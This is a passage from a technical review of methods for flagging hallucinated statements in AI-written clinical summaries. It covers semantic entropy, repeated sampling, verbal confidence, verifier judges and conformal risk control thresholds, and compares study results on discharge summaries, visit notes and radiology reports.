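The gain over plain entropy was large. With OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, the best AUROC on the AI summaries was 0.94, and the best AUPRC was 0.29, compared with 0.02 for random guessing. Processing 100 summaries took less than 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. But the test on AI summaries may overstate the method's accuracy. The 100 summaries cover only 20 patients, five summaries each, and the researchers split the data by summary, so the classifier may have trained on one summary of a patient and been tested on another.

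Even at face value, the result falls some way short of a reliable flag. The same model's best F1 score on the AI summaries was 0.41, using a smaller set of 120 features. F1 combines precision and sensitivity at a single threshold, so a system would score 0.41 if, for example, it caught 41% of the unsupported tokens and 41% of its flags were right. If the same 41% sensitivity held for whole errors, reviewers in the worked example would still have to find about 22% of the unflagged errors for the flags to break even.

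## Repeated sampling and semantic entropy tested as error detectors

Rerunning the model on the same source record can help show whether a low token probability reflects uncertainty about a fact or only about its wording. If ten more drafts give the same dose in different words, only the wording was uncertain, but if they give three different doses, the dose in the original draft needs checking. This doesn't require token probabilities, so it works with any model that the software can run repeatedly.

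### From sampled answers to a score

*Semantic entropy* measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it for question answering. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, used it to detect what they call confabulations. These are arbitrary errors, where the same model may answer the same question differently the next time. The calculation for one question has three steps:

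1. *Sample.* The model answers the question ten times. The software sets the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, high enough for the answers to vary.
2. *Group.* A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
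3. *Calculate.* If p(c) is the share of the probability that belongs to group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

When token probabilities are unavailable, the software can use the share of answers in each group as p(c). Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performs about as well.

Suppose the software asks ten times what dose of apixaban the woman in the earlier example should take. Six answers give 5 mg, three give 2.5 mg and one gives no dose:

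SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten different answers would score 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers would score zero. The score would be zero even if all ten gave the old dose of 5 mg, which the pharmacist had already halved. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help with consistent errors like this.

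Grouping answers also takes judgement. The answer without a dose doesn't contradict the others, and leaving it out would lower the score to 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues report a false alarm of this kind. Some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998, and another gave only 1998. The software put them in separate groups, so a correct answer looked uncertain. Clinical notes contain many dates and doses written with varying precision, so such false alarms could be common.

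Thresholds don't transfer easily between studies either. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) used 15 answers per question and base-10 logarithms, with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6. On that scale, the apixaban answers score 0.39, so they would fail the 0.3 cut-off but pass the 0.6 one.

### Checking sentences against other drafts

A simpler method skips the questions and compares each sentence of a draft with other complete drafts. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) generated 20 additional versions of each text and asked a language model whether each version supported the sentence. The sentence's score is the share of versions that don't support it.

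The two methods can score the same draft differently. If the ten apixaban answers were ten drafts, a sentence giving 5 mg would score 0.4, because four drafts don't support it, while a sentence giving 2.5 mg would score 0.7, so the correct dose would look more suspicious than the wrong one. Semantic entropy is 0.90 in both cases, because it measures uncertainty about the question and not support for a particular answer. Giving both doses the same score is arguably better for a flag that only prompts the clinician to open the record.

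Both methods outperformed token probabilities in their original tests. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled 1,908 sentences. The harder of their two error-detection tasks was to find sentences with major errors in passages that were not entirely invented. On this task, the best version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUPRC of 0.53, compared with 0.39 for GPT-3's average log-probability and 0.30 for random guessing. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets and found an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy calculated from token probabilities.

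However, these tests mostly measured what models remembered from training. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers because models given those passages made too few errors to study. A model summarizing a hospital stay is given the record, and its errors may come more from misreading or mixing up entries than from lack of knowledge. Sampling detects these errors only if they vary from one draft to the next.

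### Splitting a summary into questions

A discharge summary answers many questions at once. Regenerating one of its sentences doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about something else. Farquhar and colleagues ran into this problem with biographies, where a resampled sentence might describe someone's family one time and profession the next. Their solution has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
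2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, without seeing the claim.
4. The software calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, and averages it over the six questions.

Semantic entropy was tested on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from 21 biographies written by GPT-4. It ranked the claims by likely accuracy better than asking GPT-4 whether each one was likely to be true. The weakest step was writing questions about each claim, which sometimes missed obvious parts of it.

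Missing part of a claim could matter a great deal when that part is a drug dose. "Continues apixaban 5 mg twice daily" states a drug, a dose, a frequency and that the patient was already taking it. If only one of the six questions asks about the dose, and its four answers, including the original, split evenly between 5 mg and 2.5 mg, that question scores 0.69. If the answers to each of the other five questions agree, the average score is only 0.12, which barely reflects the uncertainty about the dose.

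Splitting can also remove information that makes a claim true. "Creatinine was 150 on the morning of discharge" might become "Creatinine was 150". A question about the patient's creatinine then has a different correct answer for each day of the stay, so the software may flag a correct result. If the software splits "intravenous co-amoxiclav for three days, then oral amoxicillin" into two claims about drugs, it no longer checks their order.

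Claims can also depend on each other. In the biography test, the model answered each question with the preceding text in its prompt. If a summary has already wrongly stated that the patient's kidney function is back to baseline, the model may consistently give the full apixaban dose because it fits that statement. Leaving out the preceding text would avoid this but make some questions ambiguous.

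Lists of findings are easier to split into separate claims. Hardy and colleagues split "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" into three findings, each of which makes sense alone. Results on broader clinical text are less consistent. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and Fries (2024) had several models split 2,168 notes of four types from three hospital systems, and the quality of the splits varied substantially between models.

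### Results on clinical text

In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) tested a sentence-level check on chest X-ray reports from MedVersa and RaDialog. For each X-ray, the model wrote one draft at a low temperature and ten at a higher temperature. GPT-4 counted how many of the ten supported each sentence in the low-temperature draft. The check flagged a MedVersa sentence if fewer than six drafts supported it. The researchers chose this threshold on 300 reports, aiming to flag no more than 5% of correct sentences.

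On 208 other reports, RadFlag flagged 28% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences (sensitivity), and 73% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated (precision). For RaDialog, sensitivity was 24% and precision was 71%. A stricter setting raised precision on MedVersa to 82% but lowered sensitivity to 16%.

The precision is this high partly because about 37% of MedVersa's sentences were hallucinations by the study's definition. In the earlier batch of 1,000 sentences with 50 errors, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give 14 true flags and 57 false ones, a precision of 20%. Reviewers would also have to find 34% of the unflagged errors for the flags to break even.

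RadFlag's sensitivity varied with the type of finding. It caught 38% of MedVersa's hallucinations about devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but only about 13% of those about the pleura (the lining of the lungs), a category that includes collapsed lungs. (These figures treat two column labels in the published breakdown as swapped, because the printed labels don't match the paper's totals.) A reviewer who learns to trust the flags on devices could easily overestimate how well they work for other findings.

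RadFlag counts a sampled report as support even if it gives a different size, severity or location. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because a draft might correctly place a breathing tube 2.5 inches from the point where the windpipe divides, while a high-temperature sample puts it at 3.5 inches. The rule prevents some false alarms, but it also means that disagreement about a number doesn't lower the score. In a discharge summary's medication list, the same rule could count 2.5 mg as support for 5 mg and hide a dose error.

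GPT-4 also produced the error labels by comparing each sentence with the radiologist's report, and its labels matched clinicians' labels on 84% of 547 sentences. Because GPT-4 both scored and labelled the sentences, its mistakes could make RadFlag look more accurate than it is.

Hardy and colleagues, who share a senior author with the RadFlag paper, compared several methods on MedVersa reports, including their own detector. RadFlag's AUROC of 0.80 was higher than token entropy's but lower than their detector's. Another sampling method, EigenScore, which compares the model's internal activations across samples, reached only 0.60.

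Results on discharge summaries were much worse. Xiao and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to the 200 labelled patient summaries described earlier. They asked a model to explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. The AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55 on the AI summaries, barely above chance, and somewhat higher on the doctors' summaries.

| Test | Text | Token entropy, AUROC | Sampling method, AUROC |
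|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Answers to general, biomedical and maths questions | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Findings in chest X-ray reports | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Patient summaries by doctors | 0.43 and 0.48 | 0.64 and 0.58 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Patient summaries by AI | 0.44 and 0.54 | 0.54 and 0.55 |

*The paired figures are for two models, BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B.*

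The adaptation probably explains part of the poor result. A model can explain "continue your antibiotics at home" the same way ten times whether or not the doctor prescribed them. Asking it ten times about the antibiotics in the record would be a fairer test of semantic entropy. The study also scored each token separately, and a single score for a whole sentence can't identify which word is wrong. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the full procedure, with claims and questions, would work on discharge summaries.

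### Asking the model how confident it is

Software can also prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This score doesn't require token probabilities or repeated drafts, so it is the easiest to add to a finished product.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. If nearly every sentence gets the same score, no threshold can separate the errors from the rest. Entropy from a single run of the model distinguished right from wrong answers substantially better than the reported confidence did.

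Results for larger models are more mixed. Ren and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 on 583 diagnostic cases, revealing the patient's information in six stages. They compared 27 confidence scores, but for GPT-4.1 they could test only those that don't need the model's internal probabilities. On two of the three datasets, both built around conversations between doctors and patients, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses better than token probabilities or agreement between samples. On the third, adapted from medical exam questions, agreement between samples did best and stated confidence did poorly.

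Ren and colleagues attribute some of the failures of sampling to models favoring common diseases. A patient with only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model that has learned mostly about flu may diagnose it in every sample. In their method, MedConf, the model looks up the expected symptoms of its diagnosis, lists which ones the patient's information supports, contradicts or leaves out, and then states its confidence. On one dataset with Llama-3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.13 higher than the average of the 27 other scores. A summarizer could similarly list its evidence for each statement, but Ren and colleagues tested diagnosis, which is often difficult because the patient hasn't yet provided enough information.

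Studies disagree about which of the three approaches works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that favour stated confidence, others that favour token probabilities, and others that favour agreement between samples. It also shows that the choice between stated confidence and token probabilities can depend on how researchers measure performance, even when the answers are identical. Model size may also matter. Farquhar and colleagues found that a related score, the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, seemed to improve in larger models, while semantic entropy stayed about the same. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the gap between the two scores may be smaller with current models.

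### The cost of sampling and cheaper substitutes

The full procedure for long text needs 18 answers per claim. The average visit note in the study by Asgari and colleagues has 29 sentences, so it would need 522 answers even if each sentence held only one claim. The software must also write the questions and compare the answers. RadFlag needs less computation because it generates ten extra drafts of the report and makes one comparison request per sentence.

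Xiao and colleagues took seven to eight hours to compute their version of semantic entropy for 100 summaries on one high-end graphics processor, or four to five minutes per summary. That would be acceptable for hospital-course drafts generated overnight, as in the Stanford pilot, but a GP who signs each note before the next patient would notice the delay. Running the samples in parallel would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

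Fewer samples may be enough. When SelfCheckGPT used four samples instead of 20, the correlation between its scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. Comparing the samples can also take less computation. Wang and colleagues considered it too inefficient in practice to check every sentence against every sampled radiology report, so they compared structured labels extracted from the text.

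Semantic entropy probes avoid sampling once they are trained. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while processing text. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes probes as using the hidden states from a single answer to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Because probes are trained to predict semantic entropy, not correctness, they will tend to miss the same consistent errors that sampling misses. On the AI-written patient summaries, the probes that Xiao and colleagues trained had AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.59 with the two models in the table, so they were no more dependable than sampling.

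Hardy and colleagues trained their detector directly on labelled hallucinations, so it can also learn from consistent errors. But it needs access to the model's hidden states and many labelled examples, in their case from 1,923 imaging studies. Such detectors may also transfer poorly. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hidden states, it did worse on question sets that differed from its training data. A hospital might therefore need new labels for each type of document, and probably again whenever the vendor changes the model.

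Clinical software can also compare a draft with the source record. Manakul and colleagues tested an equivalent comparison on their passages, replacing the 20 sampled versions with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. On the harder task, the AUPRC rose from 0.53 to 0.65, with one comparison per sentence instead of 20.

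## Verifier scores and thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A verifier is a second model that scores whether the source record supports a statement. Because its score doesn't depend on the summarizer's own uncertainty, it can catch an error that the summarizer would repeat in every draft. But a hospital can't choose a threshold for flagging statements from the scores alone. Conformal risk control uses labelled documents to choose the threshold, with a guaranteed limit on how often a new document will contain an unflagged hallucination.

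### Scoring a sentence against the record

An *entailment model* takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral. The software can give it the whole record at once or one sentence at a time. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to combine the sentence-by-sentence results. Under the conservative rule, a claim counts as supported only if at least one source sentence entails it and none contradicts it. The other rule averages the scores of all source sentences that aren't neutral.

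Both rules could work poorly on a medical record, because the facts in it change. In the invented discharge summary example, the admission note would list apixaban 5 mg and the pharmacist's later entry 2.5 mg. The conservative rule would correctly reject a summary sentence giving 5 mg, but it would also reject a corrected sentence giving 2.5 mg, because the admission note contradicts it. Averaging would give both sentences a middling score.

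AlignScore, a classifier that rates how well a claim matches a source text, can do the same job as an entailment model. Another option is a language-model judge, which checks the sentence against the record using a written rubric. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had GPT-5-mini rate each summary sentence as supported, partly supported or unsupported, scored as 1, 0.5 and 0. They averaged five ratings per sentence, so three ratings of "supported" and two of "partly supported" give 0.8.

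All five ratings agreed for 84% to 90% of sentences, depending on the dataset. The judge is therefore consistent, but a wrong sentence still scores 1 if the judge misreads the record the same way all five times. VeriFact, an earlier system, splits a document into single facts and checks each one against the patient's health record. Shrestha and Kim used a judge of this type to label the terms that GPT-4.1 extracted from drug labels.

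### Choosing a threshold from labelled documents

Developers often flag everything that scores below 0.5. Bedi and colleagues tried this cut-off on seven combinations of verifier and dataset. In five of them, between 15.8% and 19.6% of documents still had an unflagged hallucination. An entailment model did better on radiology reports, but only by flagging 58% of the sentences. Developers therefore need labelled documents to check whether a default cut-off flags too little or too much.

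*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for using those labels. The developer first decides what counts as a failure. In CARE, a document fails if it contains at least one unflagged hallucinated sentence. The developer also sets a limit, α, on the share of future documents that may fail.

The software flags every sentence whose support score is at or below the threshold λ. For each possible λ, it calculates R, the share of the n labelled documents that fail. It then uses the lowest λ for which

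n/(n+1)·R + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

If k of the n labelled documents contain an unflagged hallucination, R is k/n and the rule simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With n = 99 and α = 0.15, k can be at most 14.

Suppose 21 of the 99 documents fail at a threshold of 0.5, 16 at 0.6 and 12 at 0.7. At 0.6 the left side of the rule is 17/100, which is above 0.15. At 0.7 it is 13/100, so the software uses 0.7. The software then doesn't flag a sentence that the judge scores 0.8.

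The extra 1 stands for the next document, whose errors nobody has labelled. The rule counts that document as a failure in advance and still allows at most 15 failures among all 100 documents. If the next document comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being a failure is at most 15%.

The argument requires *exchangeable* documents, meaning that the new document could have swapped places with any labelled one without changing the statistics. It also requires a failure measure that never gets worse as the threshold rises. CARE's measure meets this second condition because a higher threshold only adds flags. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can miss its limit by an arbitrarily large amount when this second condition doesn't hold. The verifier doesn't have to be accurate, and its scores can have any distribution.

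Shrestha and Kim's system accepts extracted terms with high confidence and sends the rest to a human, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the accepted terms. A stricter threshold can raise this error rate if it removes more correct terms than wrong ones, so the error rate doesn't meet the condition. Their rule also omits the additional 1. On chest X-ray reports, 12.4% of the accepted terms from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those from Llama 4 Maverick were wrong. The unmet condition and the missing 1 may explain part of the excess over 10%.

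### What a limit of 15% means

A system can meet a limit on failed documents and still miss a large share of the errors. Suppose 30 of 100 notes contain one hallucination each. With α = 0.15, 15 of them may go unflagged, so flag sensitivity could be as low as 50%. In the earlier worked example, clinicians who read only the flagged text needed a sensitivity of 56% to match an unaided full read. If 10 of the 100 notes contained a hallucination, a system that flagged nothing would meet the limit.

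Because the additional 1 counts as a failure, the rule needs at least six labelled documents for a limit of 15%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, the software has to flag everything. If labelling took 92 minutes per summary, as in the UMass Amherst and Mendel study, 99 summaries would take about 150 hours.

The 15% is also an average over the calibration sets a hospital might draw. If the scores vary continuously and the hospital labels 99 documents, about one set in eleven will give a threshold at which more than 20% of future documents fail.

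A hospital can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the true failure rate stays below the limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares several ways to do this. The simplest adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to the observed failure rate, where n is the number of labelled documents and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 99 labelled documents and δ = 0.1, the margin is 12.3 percentage points, so only two of them could fail instead of 14. Some of the other methods Kotte tests need a smaller margin.

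### Deleting claims or rejecting summaries

Software can delete doubtful statements instead of showing them to a clinician. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split GPT-4's answers into claims, scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers, and removed those with low scores. They set the threshold so that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim would be correct. CARE's guarantee has the same form but covers every unflagged sentence instead of every remaining claim.

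About 25% of GPT-4's original short biographies contained no false claims. Raising this to about 80% required removing around half of the claims. In the biography of a Canadian journalist, the software removed the date and place of birth and three supposed award nominations, but kept the claims about the journalist's career.

A shorter biography may be acceptable, but a discharge summary with missing lines can be dangerous. If the software deleted the apixaban sentence in the invented summary, the GP would no longer see the wrong dose, but also wouldn't see that the patient takes a blood thinner. Deleting the correct codeine allergy would be worse. Checking a sentence flagged by mistake takes a clinician perhaps half a minute, whereas deleting that sentence creates an omission.

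*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) measures this loss. When the researchers kept only the sentences their model gave the highest confidence, the average GREEN score, a measure of report quality, fell from 0.262 to 0.097. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left answers almost empty. Such answers score well on the usual measure of factuality because an empty answer contains no false claims.

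Software can also withhold a whole summary when its score is too low. Kotte shows that if a share μ of summaries contain an error and at most a share α of the released ones may contain one, the system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all summaries, however good the score. Fox and colleagues found an error in 31.3% of scribe notes. At that rate, a system that allows errors in at most 5% of released notes must withhold at least 28% of all notes.

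Bedi and colleagues tested two ways of rejecting whole summaries, with the same 15% limit and the same judge. Rejecting summaries based on their lowest-scoring sentence discarded 28% to 84% of them, depending on the dataset, while using the average sentence score discarded 28% to 79%. On one dataset, the lowest-sentence version rejected 73% of the summaries that had no hallucinations. CARE met the same limit by flagging 8% to 24% of sentences.

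Despite these figures, at least 84% of visit notes would carry a flag under CARE. The lowest-sentence version rejected that share because each note's lowest-scoring sentence was at or below its threshold. CARE's threshold is at least as high, because flagging one hallucination in a document doesn't make up for missing another, so CARE would flag at least one sentence in each of those notes. The clinician would still have to open nearly every note, but would have only a few sentences to check in each.

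### CARE on five kinds of document

Bedi and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to summarise documents from five datasets, one with 123 documents and the others with 500 each. GPT-5, with access to the source, labelled every summary sentence as supported or unsupported. The researchers then split the documents at random 100 times, each time choosing a threshold on 70% of them and testing it on the remaining 30%. For their main results they set α at 0.15, which they describe as a moderate target rather than a clinical recommendation.

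| Dataset and type of summary | Sentences hallucinated | Sentences flagged | Hallucinations flagged | Documents with an unflagged hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench: visit notes from conversations | 4.4% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% |
| MIMIC-BHC: accounts of a hospital stay | 6.1% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% |
| MIMIC-CXR: conclusions of chest X-ray reports | 6.6% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% |
| Priv-DS: discharge summaries from all notes of a stay | 8.5% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% |
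| SumPubMed: abstracts of research articles | 4.4% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% |

The average failure rate stayed below 15% on every dataset, and the flags caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 labelled. This sensitivity is much higher than RadFlag's 24% to 28% on radiology reports, although the tasks and error rates differ. In the worked example, a sensitivity of 83% would be enough for flags to help with hallucinations even if nobody read the unflagged text. CARE handles omissions separately by pointing to sentences in the record that the summary may have left out.

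Flag precision, calculated from the first three columns, was about 22% on X-ray conclusions, 28% on visit notes, 36% on discharge summaries and 49% on research abstracts. By GPT-5's labels, most flags on clinical text were false alarms. Each discharge summary had about eight flags, which would take about four minutes to check at half a minute per flag. Writing a summary by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes.

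The failure rates of 5.7% and 6.8% are probably below the limit because the scores are coarse. Five ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 can average to only eleven values, so many sentences have the same score. If lowering the threshold by one step would remove a large batch of flags and push failures above the limit, the software has to keep the whole batch.

GPT-5's labels aren't the same as clinical judgement, so two clinicians independently labelled 46 of the documents. Together they marked 83 sentences as hallucinated, counting a sentence twice if both marked it, and CARE's thresholds flagged 73 of the 83 (88%). However, 29 of the 46 documents had also been used to choose the thresholds, and 60 of the 83 sentences came from the 15 visit notes. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about clinical text other than visit notes.

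### Better verifiers need fewer flags

The guarantee holds for a poor verifier too, but the software has to flag more sentences to meet the limit. Bedi and colleagues ran the same procedure on visit notes with several verifiers:

| Verifier | Sentences flagged | Hallucinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 13.7% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 17.4% | 88.4% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 48.3% | 86.9% |
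| AlignScore | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| BERT text similarity | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B as judge | 100% | 100% |

At similar sensitivity, the entailment model produced 3.5 times as many flags as GPT-5-mini. Its precision was about 8%, so a clinician would have to check roughly 12 flags to find one hallucination. The small Qwen model met the limit only because the software flagged every sentence, which doesn't help the clinician.

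Chen and colleagues viewed entailment models more favourably. In tests on biographies, maths problems and general questions, these models matched or outperformed language-model judges with less than a hundredth of the computation. The judges were open models, some of them very small, which may explain part of the disagreement. The type of source may also matter, because a sentence in a visit note often combines several remarks from a conversation. Checking such a sentence may be harder for an entailment model than matching a claim to a Wikipedia article.

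GPT-5-mini also had an advantage in the comparison because it is in the same model family as GPT-5, which supplied the labels. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of its efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from a different company and needed only slightly more flags, so the shared family probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

Using the judge to score the support for each sentence cost less than one US cent for an average visit note and about seven cents for a discharge summary based on 24.5 notes. The entailment models and AlignScore can run on a hospital's own computers, which keeps patient data on site. A hospital that needs to keep its data on site would either accept more flags from these models or use a larger local model as the judge.

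### A visit note with six flags

Bedi and colleagues publish one complete example from ACI-Bench. A man of 58 with heart failure sees his doctor after an emergency visit for breathlessness, which began while he was playing tennis in the heat. The generated note has 33 sentences, and the threshold is 0.70. The judge gave 27 sentences a perfect score of 1. The software flagged the other six, all of them about the plan:

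| Flagged sentence, shortened | Support score | GPT-5's label |
|---|---|---|
| Add carvedilol to help control blood pressure | 0.50 | Supported |
| Continue a low-salt diet | 0.50 | Supported |
| Monitor blood pressure and report changes | 0.10 | Unsupported |
| Schedule a follow-up appointment | 0.00 | Supported |
| Nurse will review medications and give instructions | 0.50 | Unsupported |
| Patient will be monitored and report concerns | 0.10 | Supported |

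The six flagged sentences include both of those that GPT-5 labelled as unsupported, so the flag sensitivity is 100% and the precision is 33%. The flag density is 18%. A clinician could check all six quickly, and nothing in them looks dangerous.

But some of GPT-5's labels are questionable. It accepted the sentence about a follow-up appointment, although the doctor never arranges one in the published conversation and the judge rated the sentence "unsupported" all five times. It also rejected the sentence about monitoring blood pressure but accepted a nearly identical one about monitoring the patient's condition. If a clinician counted both accepted sentences as hallucinations, the precision of the same flags would double to 67%.

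The unflagged text may also contain an error. The doctor prescribes "an extra dose of lasix", which suggests that the patient already takes this diuretic, but the note lists Lasix under new medications. The judge gave that line a score of 1. If the listing is wrong, a later doctor could misunderstand the patient's total dose, which would matter more than anything in the six flagged sentences. CARE's failure measure gives all hallucinations equal weight. Bedi and colleagues say that developers could weight them by severity, but their datasets have no clinically validated weights.

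### When the labels are wrong

The guarantee covers only the errors that the labels record. On visit notes, GPT-5 marked about half of the sentences that the clinicians considered hallucinated. CARE still flagged most of the ones GPT-5 missed, because the judge had given them low scores. Even so, three of the 15 visit notes (20%) had an unflagged hallucination by one clinician's labels, and four (27%) did by the other's. Both rates are above the 15% limit, but 15 notes are too few to show that the true rate is also above it.

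Labels from clinicians would be more relevant than labels from GPT-5, but clinicians can disagree. In the 16 accounts of hospital stays, one clinician marked 12 sentences as hallucinated and the other marked six, only four of which the first had also marked. A hospital would have to decide whose labels to base the guarantee on.

To test the effect of incorrect labels, Bedi and colleagues relabeled some hallucinated sentences as "supported" in the calibration data and chose new thresholds. They then measured failures against the original labels. The figures are percentages of documents with an unflagged hallucination.

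| Errors added to the calibration labels | Visit notes | Hospital stays | X-ray conclusions | Discharge summaries | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 12.5 | 5.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| 20% of hallucinations missed at random | 14.7 | 15.8 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| 50% missed at random | 17.9 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Missed where the judge also erred | 17.3 | 16.2 | 11.8 | 27.1 | 6.6 |

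Random label errors have fairly little effect until they become common. When the labelling model and the judge made the same mistakes (last row), the failure rate on discharge summaries more than doubled. A hallucination that both accept is treated as a correct sentence during calibration, so the software does not raise the threshold. In the visit notes that clinicians checked, GPT-5 missed 19 hallucinated sentences, and the judge gave seven of these a perfect score.

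The evidence that automatic labels can be unreliable is stronger for radiology reports. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that generate ten reports for an X-ray and return a set meant to include at least one acceptable report. Earlier work had calibrated such methods with CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from a generated report and compares them with those in the original report. When radiologists rated 970 generated reports against the images, CheXbert's scores had no positive correlation with their ratings. The original reports were part of the problem, since the radiologists judged 30 of 97 unacceptable.

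With a target of 70%, one method calibrated on CheXbert returned about five reports per X-ray, and at least one was acceptable 67% to 68% of the time. Another method reached 75% to 76%, but only by returning nearly all ten reports. The methods came close to the target despite poor labels because a large set is likely to contain an acceptable report. A flagging system could similarly meet its limit by highlighting most of the text.

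Better automatic labels are possible. For example, GREEN counts clinically significant errors and discounts minor ones, and its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the radiologists' ratings. Kontogeorgis and colleagues still recommend checking any automatic measure against expert ratings, because "conformal guarantees apply to the defined loss, not automatically to clinical safety".

### Averages and changing documents

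Even with perfect labels, an error limit that holds on average can be far exceeded for one kind of document. When Shrestha and Kim extracted terms from US drug labels, 2.3% of the terms were wrong overall, so a 5% error limit across all sections required no human review. But in the section on use in children, 25.7% were wrong. With a separate threshold for each section, the system sent every term in that section to a human, along with 60% of the terms about drug interactions.

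A hospital could set separate thresholds for discharge summaries from surgery, paediatrics and psychiatry in the same way, but it would need labelled documents for each. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues (2024) extended Mohri and Hashimoto's method to provide guarantees that hold across chosen subgroups. Neither approach guarantees that a particular patient's summary is safe.

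Document length is one reason the average may not hold. Bedi and colleagues chose thresholds on short discharge summaries and tested them on long ones, and 17.5% of the long ones had an unflagged hallucination. In the same test on the other four datasets, the rate stayed below 15%. Longer summaries give the model more chances to make an error that the flags miss. A hospital that calibrates on routine admissions should therefore be cautious about using the threshold for patients with long, complicated stays.

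Larger changes in the data can weaken the guarantee further. Kotte tested thresholds set on one dataset on another, using general tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. In 16 of these transfers, the model's error rate on the new dataset was above the limit before the threshold was applied. It was still above the limit afterward in 14 of them, and a method that adjusted the threshold after each answer did no better. Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee failed when the test data differed from the calibration data or contained distracting material.

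A new summarizer also requires new calibration and can greatly change the clinician's workload. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama-3.3-70B with other models and recalibrated, failures stayed below 15%, but the share of visit-note sentences flagged rose from 13.7% to 37.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for GPT-5. Bedi and colleagues suggest that these models write more sentences that the judge rates as only partly supported. Such sentences could be reasonable inferences, like the mention of diabetes in Abridge's metformin example, but with GPT-5 the clinician would still see colour on more than half of the note's sentences.

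A hospital can check whether an old threshold still works by labelling new documents from time to time. Kotte tested a monitor that receives the correct answer for every output, including those the system withheld. The monitor approved none of the 16 transfers, but it released 65% to 97% of outputs on data where the limit was achievable. For flagged summaries, this kind of monitoring would require someone to keep checking a sample of the unflagged sentences against the record.

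## Confident errors and uncertainty that comes from the record

A *confident error* is a wrong statement that gets a high-confidence score. Whether an error is confident depends on which uncertainty score is used, so a verifier may catch an error that repeated sampling misses. Conversely, a sentence sometimes gets a low-confidence score even though it correctly reports that the doctors were unsure.

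### Five kinds of confident error

The examples below are invented, and the last three columns are deductions from how the scores work, not test results.

| Error | Example | Token probability | Repeated sampling | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old error copied forward | In 2019 a doctor entered a stroke in the wrong patient's chart. Every later note repeats it, and so does the summary | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
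| Stale medication list | The summary gives the apixaban dose from admission, which a pharmacist later halved | Catches it if both doses had a fair probability | Catches it if the drafts differ | Catches it if the later entry is in its input |
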